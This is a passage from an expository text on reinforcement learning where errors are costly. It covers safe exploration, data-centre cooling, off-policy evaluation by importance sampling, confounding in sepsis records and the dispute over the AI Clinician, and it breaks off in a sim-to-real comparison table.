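*PACE* (2026), a paper on decision timing in puzzles, points out that an error in a sliding puzzle can only waste moves. Whether a medical treatment can be undone is harder to judge. A doctor can turn a drip back to its old rate in a second, but fluid that has already entered the body may collect in the tissues and damage organs. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) mentions this long-term effect. A treatment therefore counts as reversible only if the patient's earlier state can be restored. No patient returns to exactly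 the same state, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

### How rare harm adds up

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 25,920 decisions in 90 days. Suppose it takes a random action in one step out of 100, and one random action in 100 damages something. The chance of damage in any one step is then 1 in 10,000. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one damaging event in 90 days is

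$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{25{,}920} \approx 0.93$$

To keep that chance below 1 percent, the risk per step has to be below about 1 in 2.6 million. Testing cannot easily establish a risk that small, because 95 percent confidence would require nearly 8 million steps without damage, which would take more than 70 years.

More efficient learning cannot remove the problem entirely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" choice, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell them apart beforehand. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because a learner that tries one of them may never recover and a learner that tries neither may miss the high reward. Most learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that a learner can make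 up for any error later. Where that assumption fails, information about the danger has to come from a source other than the learner's own trials, and methods for safe exploration differ mainly in which source they use.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, get it from a prior belief about the environment, such as a rough map. They allow the learner to explore only in ways that leave it likely to get home. If someone recalls it at a random time $T$, some return policy must bring it back to the home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$:

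$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\pi_{\text{return}}}(\text{reach } s_0 \mid S_T)\big] \ge \delta$$

The average is taken over all the environments the learner considers possible, and a single return policy has to work across them. If the way back is through the left door in half of these environments and through the right door in the other half, a way back always exists, but the learner doesn't know which door to take.

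Finding out whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a cautious approximation. The program computes the best return policy and a lower bound on its chance of success from each state. It then looks for the most informative exploration that keeps this bound at $\delta$ or above, takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again.

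One test of the method used a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, mapped from satellite height data. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. With ordinary exploration, it soon got stuck in a crater and could learn nothing more. Exploring cautiously, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain with $\delta$ at 0.98, and about eleven times as much with $\delta$ at 0.70.

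The guarantee is only as reliable as the prior belief. A 2 percent chance of stranding may be acceptable for one rover, but a company that accepts the same risk for each of 1,000 boilers could lose 20. The basic condition requires only that the system can return eventually, which may be too late for a patient short of oxygen, though the method also supports a stricter version with a time limit. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later offered similar guarantees with less computation, using a method that expands outward from states the user knows to be safe.

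A learner without a map of which actions can be undone can learn this from its own failures. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) jointly trains a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which tries to restore the starting conditions. Before each forward action, the program checks $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the reset policy's expected return after that action. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this is the estimated probability of getting back. When it falls below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. If several resets in a row fail, a person has to intervene.

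In a simulated task in which a robot arm pushed a puck, Eysenbach and colleagues' method eventually achieved the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated robot running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. But they acknowledge that the learner cannot recognise a danger until it has met that danger, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. They also note that the method treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. Halving the number of resets saves a robotics laboratory a lot of work, but in intensive care the first failure may be a death. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, so that the learner can call for help once it is in one.

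Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from the order of events. For example, a glass is often whole and later broken, but never the reverse. They show a neural network two observations from the same run in random order and train it to predict which came first. If its prediction is nearly certain, the change between them is probably irreversible, whereas a prediction near 50 percent suggests that the system moves back and forth. A program can then penalize or reject actions that seem hard to reverse.

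An agent penalized for irreversible actions solved all of 1,000 Sokoban levels. Another test required crossing a lawn with a stone path, where each step on the grass spoiled it. An agent that rejected irreversible actions learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass, although it learned more slowly. However, its classifier had learned which actions were irreversible from the movements of a random policy, which must have spoiled plenty of grass, and nobody can collect data that way in a hospital.

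The estimate also depends on who produced the data. If a doctor always orders a scan before an operation, the network may rate the scan as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that their estimate $\bar\phi$ is at least half of the true probability of return $\phi$ under the policy that produced the data. A very low estimate therefore means that this policy rarely returns to the earlier state, but an action with a high estimate may still be unsafe. A blanket penalty on irreversible actions would also discourage some of the best outcomes, such as curing a patient.

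Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replace the classifier with a simple count of how often the learner gets back to a state within $K$ steps. They add a rollback that returns the learner to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a small grid world with a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8 percent. In their tests, most of the benefit came from the rollback, which amounts to a free reset. A simulator can do this by leaving one variable unchanged, but a chemical plant would need a physical way to undo the reaction.

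Plaut and colleagues get the missing information from a person instead. Their learner asks a mentor for help whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's and that it asks less and less often, even when some errors cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had earlier proved that the total chance of catastrophe in such a scheme can go to zero. This is stronger than showing that the average chance per step goes to zero, because small chances add up over many steps.

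This works only if both the mentor and the learner's sense of similarity are good. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of measurements, or dimensions, grows. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the average shortfall per step that the bound allows takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. A real system may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

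### Three hours on a server floor

Google explored directly on a working data centre. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled the fans and water valves of many dozens of cooling units on one server floor. Every 30 seconds during the exploration phase, their program changed each control $u$ by a random amount $v$ and kept the result within a safe range:

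$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t + v)\big), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

The team chose the ranges from historical data. The limit $\Delta$ on each change protected the hardware, because large jumps can wear it out and wear does not reverse. (Operators limit how often a chiller may switch on for the same reason.)

After three hours of this, the program had a linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures from the last two and a half minutes of measurements. It then planned the cheapest sequence of settings, applied only the first one, and planned again 30 seconds later. Existing methods typically took weeks to set up the cooling of a new floor.

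The team also trained a model on a week of records from the old controllers. It had 56 times as much data as the model trained on random exploration, but it controlled conditions less accurately and cost more to run. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little about the effects of other settings. A third model, trained on three hours in which the program always chose the settings that looked best, had the highest costs. The model from random exploration was the cheapest of the three in each of four combinations of water temperature and server load, although each ran for only about a day.

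Lazic and colleagues estimated that the floor's cooling costs could be about 9 percent lower than with the old controllers, but said that a precise figure would need longer experiments. The old controllers were still cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

Several features of the floor made random exploration acceptable. Temperatures along the racks respond slowly, so a poor setting that lasts 30 seconds has little effect before the program can change it. Years of ordinary operation had shown which settings were safe. Within those settings a linear model was accurate enough, and because the layout repeats, data from one unit helped to predict the behaviour of others. Three hours would have been far too short for a large neural network, as the team suggests. A plasma can escape control within a fraction of a second, which leaves no comparable time to correct a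 poor setting.

Exploration on people is possible too when the actions are mild enough. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), Trella, Zhang and colleagues enrolled 79 dental patients and let a learning program decide twice a day, for 70 days, whether to send each one a message encouraging toothbrushing. The program randomized its choices and updated its policy every week. If it failed to produce a schedule, the fallback was to send each message with probability 0.5. Choosing at random is an acceptable fallback only when both actions are safe, so it would not be acceptable for setting the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure.

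### Learning and judging from records

Where exploration is too dangerous, a team can use offline learning, which derives a policy from records of past decisions without trying new actions. The AI Clinician learned its sepsis treatments this way. But records cover only some combinations of state and action, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes, and an algorithm can easily overestimate how well the others would turn out. When Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on sepsis records, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no comparable patients who had gone untreated, so the data could not correct the algorithm's estimate that minimal treatment would be better.

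Someone therefore has to check the policy before a doctor uses it, and the same records are usually all there is to check it with. The standard method of off-policy evaluation is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

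$R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$. The weight $w_n$ is the product of one ratio for each decision made for that patient. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would have made the decision, divided by the probability that the doctors would have made it. With enough data and correct probabilities, the estimate is right on average.

Suppose 3,855 patients each go through ten yes-or-no decisions, and doctors choose either option with equal probability. The new policy prescribes one particular option at each decision. Patients whose treatment matches the policy at all ten decisions get a weight of $1/0.5^{10} = 1{,}024$, and everyone else gets a weight of zero. The expected number of matching patients is $3{,}855/1{,}024$, or about 4.

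Suppose four patients match, and $R$ is 1 for survival and 0 for death. If three of them survive, the estimated survival rate is $3 \times 1{,}024 / 3{,}855$, or 80 percent. If all four survive, it is 106 percent. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$ keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent, but it still depends on four patients.

Real records are hardly better. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that the effective sample size, the number of patients who count toward the estimate, was only "a few dozen" in a sepsis cohort of 3,855. Their 2018 analysis puts the average effective sample size at 25. Doctors chose among 25 treatment combinations every four hours. Even this many patients matched the policy being evaluated because doctors' choices are partly predictable and the matching patients had unusually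 short stays, averaging 3.7 decision periods against 13 for all patients.

Short stays suggest that the patients whose treatment matched a policy differ from the others. One version of importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every alternative, including the doctors' own practice. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy had never needed either fluids or vasopressors, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

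A team can avoid matching by fitting a model of how patients respond and running the new policy in the model. In the 2018 analysis, this gave steadier results, but they were not believable. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors' treatment was worth about 30. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, even though a policy under which nobody died would be worth only about 50.

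### Small changes and new strategies

The 2019 guidelines conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. The ten-decision example supports this. If the new policy makes one decision and leaves the other nine to the doctors, about 1,928 of the 3,855 patients' records match it. If it makes two, about 964 do, and each further decision halves the number again.

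The sepsis records suggest that a policy can be close to existing practice and still be hard to evaluate. Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy that always chose the treatment doctors gave most often in each patient state. No fixed rule could be closer to what doctors did, but only 167 of the 3,855 patients were treated as it recommended throughout, because doctors' choices vary. A policy that allows several treatments with different probabilities is much easier to evaluate, and it also leaves the final choice to the doctor.

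Past records may not cover even a slight change. At Google's data centre, a week of data from the old controllers was a poor guide to settings well within the safe range, because those controllers had hardly varied them.

Conversely, records can sometimes yield a strategy far better than any they contain. Grinsztajn and colleagues collected random attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart, which lasted 20 steps on average. They trained their reversibility estimate on these attempts and used it to reject risky moves. An otherwise random policy then kept the pole up, seemingly indefinitely, in a test limited to 50,000 steps. The random attempts had two advantages that a hospital's records lack: they included both possible moves in many positions, and the measurements covered everything that mattered about the pole.

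Industry offers a less artificial case. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 percent from offline learning in a production data centre. Learning from records can evidently lead to a substantial improvement, although the policy had to be deployed to confirm it. A large saving may also come from many small adjustments, so the figure doesn't show that the policy differed radically from past operation.

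The guidelines' claim holds up best if a "small" change means one that past operators sometimes made in similar situations, regardless of its numerical size. Evaluating any other change requires new data. A plant with slow dynamics and known safe ranges can collect that data in a few hours of bounded exploration. A hospital can randomize a single decision between two treatments that doctors already consider acceptable, and it will learn more about that decision than it would from four patients who happened to match on all ten decisions.

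## Acting on an incomplete picture: sepsis treatment

Hospital records can mislead a learning program even about treatments that doctors use every day, because they contain the decision and the outcome but often not the reason. Doctors decide partly on things that are never recorded in a form a program can use, such as how a patient looks or what the family has asked for. Researchers have studied the consequences most closely in sepsis, where they have argued since 2018 about a system called the AI Clinician.

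### What the chart leaves out

Under partial observability, the controller receives an observation $o$ instead of the true state $s$. The observation occurs with probability $O(o \mid s)$, and several states can produce the same one. The controller can do better by using its history $h$, everything it has observed and done so far. The history gives it a belief $b(s) = P(s \mid h)$, the probability of each possible state.

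In Atari games, the last few frames usually supply the information missing from the current one, but a patient's chart has gaps that a longer history does not fill. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid balance, which can be incorrect because electronic records cannot capture water lost through the skin and breath. A program working from an incorrect balance may advise more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

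The Dota network also had a partial view, but it learned from its own games, so every action in its training data depended only on what it had observed. Hospital data come from doctors who observed more than the record contains. What they noticed can be a confounder, a factor related to both the treatment and the outcome.

### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose 200 patients have the same infection, and their doctors can tell severe cases from mild ones.

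| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet twice as many treated patients died, because doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases. If $x$ is severity and $a$ is the treatment, the pooled death rate in the record is

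$$P(\text{death} \mid a) = \sum_x P(\text{death} \mid a, x)\,P(x \mid a)$$

To choose a treatment, a hospital needs the death rate that would result from giving $a$ to everyone:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_x P(\text{death} \mid a, x)\,P(x)$$

The formulas differ only in the last term. The first uses the mix of patients who received the treatment, and the second uses the mix in the whole population. Half of all patients are severe, so treating everyone would give a death rate of 27.5 percent and treating nobody would give 35 percent.

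A program can make this correction if the record contains severity, but usually the record contains only rough indicators of it. Suppose the doctors judge severity perfectly, while the record holds only the result of a blood test that classifies 80 percent of each group correctly.

| Patients | In the record: treated / untreated | True effect: treated / untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Test says severe | 47% / 35% | 41% / 50% |
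| Test says mild | 28% / 13% | 14% / 20% |

Even among patients with the same test result, the drug still appears to increase deaths. A program that knew the true death rates would correctly treat everyone despite the imperfect test. The problem arises during learning, when the program has to estimate those rates from the decisions of better-informed doctors. A test that is 95 percent accurate only partly solves this. The drug would then correctly appear to help patients with a severe result, but among those with a mild result, the recorded death rate would be 12.8 percent with treatment and 10.6 percent without it.

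In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that policies learned from real patients' data had this bias and avoided aggressive treatment. They developed a method to reduce it. Their system also offers doctors several treatments instead of one and identifies those that appear rarely in the data.

Confounding can also make a drug look more effective than it is. Doctors normally increase vasopressors when a patient's blood pressure stays too low. But *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that they often withdraw these drugs because the patient is moving to comfort care. The record then shows a lower dose followed by death, without a label explaining why the dose was lowered. A program that imitates doctors could learn to withdraw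 the drug from patients in shock, while one that learns from outcomes could overrate the drug because the patients taken off it were already expected to die. Practice also varies widely. Across studies, 0 to 84 percent of patients who died in intensive care had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn.

### How the AI Clinician works

A team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. The team built the system from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, using 48 variables per patient, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. They summarized up to 72 hours of each stay in four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar values into 750 states. Two further states represented discharge and death.

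The actions were 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. The team estimated the transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ by counting how often patients in state $s$ moved to state $s'$ after treatment $a$, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.

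The team then used policy iteration, which alternates between two calculations. The first finds the value of every state under the current policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

The second changes the policy to the best action in each state, given those values:

$$\pi(s) \leftarrow \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

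The two calculations repeat until the policy stops changing. With 750 states and 25 actions, a computer can solve the problem exactly, so the policy is the best one for the model. Whether it is good for patients depends on how well the model describes them. The designers acknowledged that their data only partly captured a patient's condition, and they used an ordinary Markov decision process as an approximation.

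They built 500 such models from different selections of the data and scored each model's policy by importance sampling. They kept the policy with the best lower confidence bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. Its estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations.

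If survival earns 100 and death −100, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8 percent of patients would die, whereas 16.4 percent of the patients in these units died in hospital. The designers noted that all efforts to develop new sepsis treatments over 10 to 15 years had failed. The claim that adjusting two familiar treatments would halve deaths therefore needed strong evidence.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

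Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out an odd result in the original study, where a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. The system's designers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* with the same explanation as Gottesman and colleagues, that only the healthiest patients receive treatment matching such a policy. They argued that this bias could not account for their own policy's score, because their policy gave more vasopressors than the doctors did.

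But the learned policy's higher vasopressor doses show only that it differs from a policy of giving no drugs, not which patients its score depends on.

Jeter and colleagues argued that the learned policy's score depended on the easy patients. When a patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no effect on the policy's score if the policy would have treated that patient differently. Komorowski and colleagues answered that little can be inferred wherever two policies disagree, whichever is right, and that nothing indicated a preference for less sick patients. They are right about how the evaluation method works, but it leaves the policy's new advice largely untested for difficult patients, with whom a hospital would most want help.

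The critics also objected to the four-hour steps. Suppose a patient's hourly blood pressure readings are 80, 50, 70 and 80, and the doctor gives a vasopressor after the second. The four-hour average is 70, above the usual minimum of 65, so the record shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor. An algorithm trained on such records could learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal pressure. The designers conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise between having enough data and being able to follow sudden changes.

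Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system, and this part of their critique is weaker. They used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. The designers replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. They also noted that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, most probably for some reason outside the data. That is a good defence against the example, but it also illustrates the larger problem, because the designers' own system learned from thousands of decisions whose reasons are equally unavailable.

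The two teams also disagreed about the reward. The critics wanted it to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure, so that the learner would connect low pressure with the need for treatment. The designers cited trials in which pursuing better short-term measurements had reduced survival. Both teams agreed that the system should not yet treat patients, and the designers wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

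### Discharged on vasopressors

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues tested this more directly. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with its designers' own code and looked for patients for whom it gave surprising advice or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then used the model to simulate what would happen to these patients and compared the results with the medical notes.

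One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors had already reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, but the policy recommended restarting both at larger doses, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. For patients in her state, doctors had most often given very little fluid and no vasopressor. Of those who received this treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. Only six patients had received the treatment the policy recommended, and all six survived.

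Six survivors out of six is weak evidence that the stronger treatment is better than one with 148 survivors out of 161, or 92 percent. If the stronger treatment made no difference, the chance that all six patients would survive would still be $0.92^6$, or about 60 percent. A method that picks the best average among many treatments will often pick one given to only a few patients who happened to do well. In the 100 states where the policy's recommended treatment was rarest, that treatment had been observed an average of 6.4 times, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' usual choice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the policy recommended one in 87. Chance results in small samples could therefore explain the policy's high vasopressor doses, whether or not those doses help patients.

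The model's predictions were also implausible. Among simulated patients who went home and survived, 52.8 percent were still on vasopressors in their last step, compared with 4.9 percent in the training data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before they leave intensive care. Ji and colleagues suggest two causes. The action recorded the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who needed the drug only briefly appeared to be on it at discharge. The data also stopped after 20 steps, and the software treated patients still in intensive care as if their stay had ended then, with their eventual survival or death. The model therefore learned that seriously ill patients can leave at any moment.

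The designers had checked their model by simulating 2.5 million stays. The simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, against 14.42 in the data, and the death rates matched almost exactly. Ji and colleagues found that the distributions were very different despite the similar averages, with far too many short stays in the simulation.

A second patient had advanced lung cancer and died. Every simulation from his starting state ended in survival, although better doses of fluid and vasopressors could not have treated his cancer. The policy chose treatment for an average member of his cluster, and the clusters did not distinguish patients with lung cancer from others.

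### Results that change with the method

If a learned policy reflects real facts about sepsis, reasonable changes to the method should not alter it much. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested this with a neural-network method on data from 7,956 patients. They changed one design choice at a time and compared how often each policy recommended no vasopressor.

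| Version | Doctors gave none | Policy gave none |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour steps, with treatment history | 84% | 40% |
| A similar network for summarizing history | 84% | 23% |
| Past treatments left out | 84% | 0% |
| Four-hour steps | 74% | 29% |
| Only the random starting weights changed | 84% | 27–48% |

When the state omits past treatments, the policy gives more treatment all the time, probably because the omission makes more treatment look beneficial. Too much fluid or vasopressor can do lasting harm, and doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. The patients who receive more are therefore often those who have had less so far, which makes them likely to do better. Without the treatment history, their better outcomes seem to come from the additional treatment. Earlier systems that used the same kind of network had also left out this history.

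The random starting weights are more troubling because they have no medical meaning. Policies trained from different starting weights recommended different doses but had similar estimated values, so the estimates could not show which policy was better. Lu and colleagues contrast this with games, where a researcher can find out by playing.

How a simulator handles rarely used treatments can change how treatment policies compare. ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from patient records, is used to compare learning methods. It estimates a treatment's effect in a given patient state only if doctors gave it more than 20 times in that state, so the software needs a rule for the other treatments. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) reports results under two such rules. If the simulator fills the gaps with averages, choosing treatments at random scores 0.780, almost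 the same as the doctors' 0.782. If it ends the simulated stay when a policy chooses an unsupported treatment, random choice scores 0.008 and the doctors score 0.416. Under the averaging rule, the benchmark cannot show that a new policy is good, because random treatment scores almost as well as the doctors.

Larger datasets do not necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. Standard methods found a small but statistically significant gain over the doctors, and an extra reward for an earlier outcome made the evidence look much stronger. The gain shrank once the study removed confounding. Importance sampling did not help check the result because its effective sample was only about 94 of 44,894 patients. Policies built on language models are also hard to evaluate. In *Evaluable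 Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), two evaluation methods disagreed about whether some were better or worse than existing care.

### Narrower questions

Later researchers asked questions that they had a better chance of answering from the records. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four decisions that experts would consider dangerous, rather than trying to identify the best treatment. Several of the team had helped design the AI Clinician.

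| Situation | Dangerous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Adequate blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

Across all the data, doctors made these dangerous decisions 2.2 percent of the time. The original AI Clinician made them 6 percent less often. The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each one, which lowered its rate to 1.9 percent, 12 percent below the doctors' rate.

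This kind of test is especially useful because a doctor can read the four rules and disagree with them. It also shows the limits of a penalty, since the retrained system still recommended dangerous decisions 18,929 times. A hard constraint could have ruled them out. In two of the situations, doctors also had high rates of decisions classed as dangerous, which suggests that the rules leave out some context. The patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be otherwise fairly well, so their doctors may have had good reason to wait.

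Festor and colleagues conclude that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 while the doctors scored about 0. If they kept the original scale, 99.5 means that almost nobody would die, which is too implausible for the estimate to be good evidence of how much the penalty reduced performance.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, reduced the 25 choices to two. Their patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, and the only decision each hour was whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. They trained the system on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 more patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others.

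Under the learned rule, 87 percent of the external patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31 percent whose doctors started it. They would also have received it earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for measured differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment agreed with the rule (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 27 percent). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood pressure stays low after 12 hours, did worse than the doctors.

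The team looked for confounding more thoroughly than the earlier studies had. They checked whether agreement with the rule also predicted something it could not plausibly affect, whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, and found no significant link. They also calculated that a hidden confounder could explain the whole result if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and death by a ratio of about 1.46. In the example with 200 patients, severity makes treatment four times as likely and death at least six times as likely. The study adjusted for many signs of severity, so only the unmeasured remainder matters, but even fairly weak remaining links could explain the result. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had brought it under control.

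The result was also no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. The rule concerns a single drug, but nearly tripling the number of patients who receive it is a large change. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14 percent received it in the hour the rule recommended. The study gives good reason to test earlier vasopressin, but it doesn't establish that the rule saves lives.

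### Tests with doctors and patients

Even a perfect estimate from records would not fully show how well the system would work in a hospital, because its advice would go to a doctor, who may change or ignore it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore treats a prospective test as a separate step that has to examine the whole intervention, including the burden of alerts and how doctors adapt.

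Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied both AI advice on sepsis treatment and its effect on doctors. Their system finds the 100 past cases most similar to a patient's and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 new patients, its advice scored better overall than the doctors' decisions, but it scored 2.98 points worse for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. That gap could be due to chance, but the drop compared with simpler cases was statistically significant. This supports the critics' concern that a good overall score can hide poor advice on hard cases, although the evidence comes from a different system.

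The team then gave written descriptions of six complex cases to 228 critical-care physicians. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians without advice chose one of the best treatments 47.1 percent of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3 percent of the time, although always following it would have led to one of the best treatments only 31.8 percent of the time. Many had apparently reconsidered when the advice was poor and chosen a similar but better treatment. The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid did slightly worse than those without help. Scoring the advice alone against patient records could not have predicted these results.

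Researchers from the AI Clinician project had run a similar experiment earlier. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the system's suggestions changed doctors' prescriptions. Both experiments tested doctors' decisions without treating patients, so neither could measure survival.

Most of the good results from trials with real patients are for systems that do not recommend treatment. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomized trials with about 100,000 patients, published up to November 2025. Eight trials found an improvement in some part of the process of care, such as how early staff recognized that a patient was getting worse, but only two found a reduction in deaths. One of those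 two tested a model that predicts sepsis and the other an early-warning system, so both systems alerted doctors to a patient and left the treatment to them.

Even sepsis warning systems vary a great deal. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a prospective study of one alert, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomized, and doctors may respond faster to some kinds of patients than to others. The same review reports that independent researchers tested another widely used alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, and found that it caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

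*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids is still retrospective. The vasopressin rule is a good candidate for a randomized trial because it concerns one drug that doctors already use and yields a definite prediction. If earlier vasopressin reduced deaths from 40 to 35 percent, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Random assignment would also balance the groups, on average, for everything not recorded in the chart.

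## When the simulator differs from the real system

Nobody can simulate a patient with sepsis well enough to test a treatment policy on a computer. Engineers can simulate machines more accurately because they know the equations for heat in a pipe or current in a coil. They can let a learner make its mistakes in a simulator and then copy the finished policy to the real machine. The policy often performs worse there than in the simulator, and engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

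A policy trained in a simulator can be expected to perform somewhat worse on the real system, since every simulator is approximate. The loss is often larger than one would expect from the simulator's average accuracy, because the learner chose the policy based on its scores in the simulator.

### Why optimization finds the errors

In the hot-water tank example, a real warm tank has a 50 percent chance of going cold within the hour if the controller waits, which makes constant heating the better policy. The next table shows each policy's expected sum of rewards in the simulator, and which policy the learner chooses, when the simulator sets this chance at the correct 50 percent and when it sets it at 40 or 60 percent.

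| Chance of cooling in the simulator | Score for heating | Score for waiting | Learner's choice | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | −18.5 | Waiting | −21.7 |
| 50% | −20 | −21.7 | Heating | −20 |
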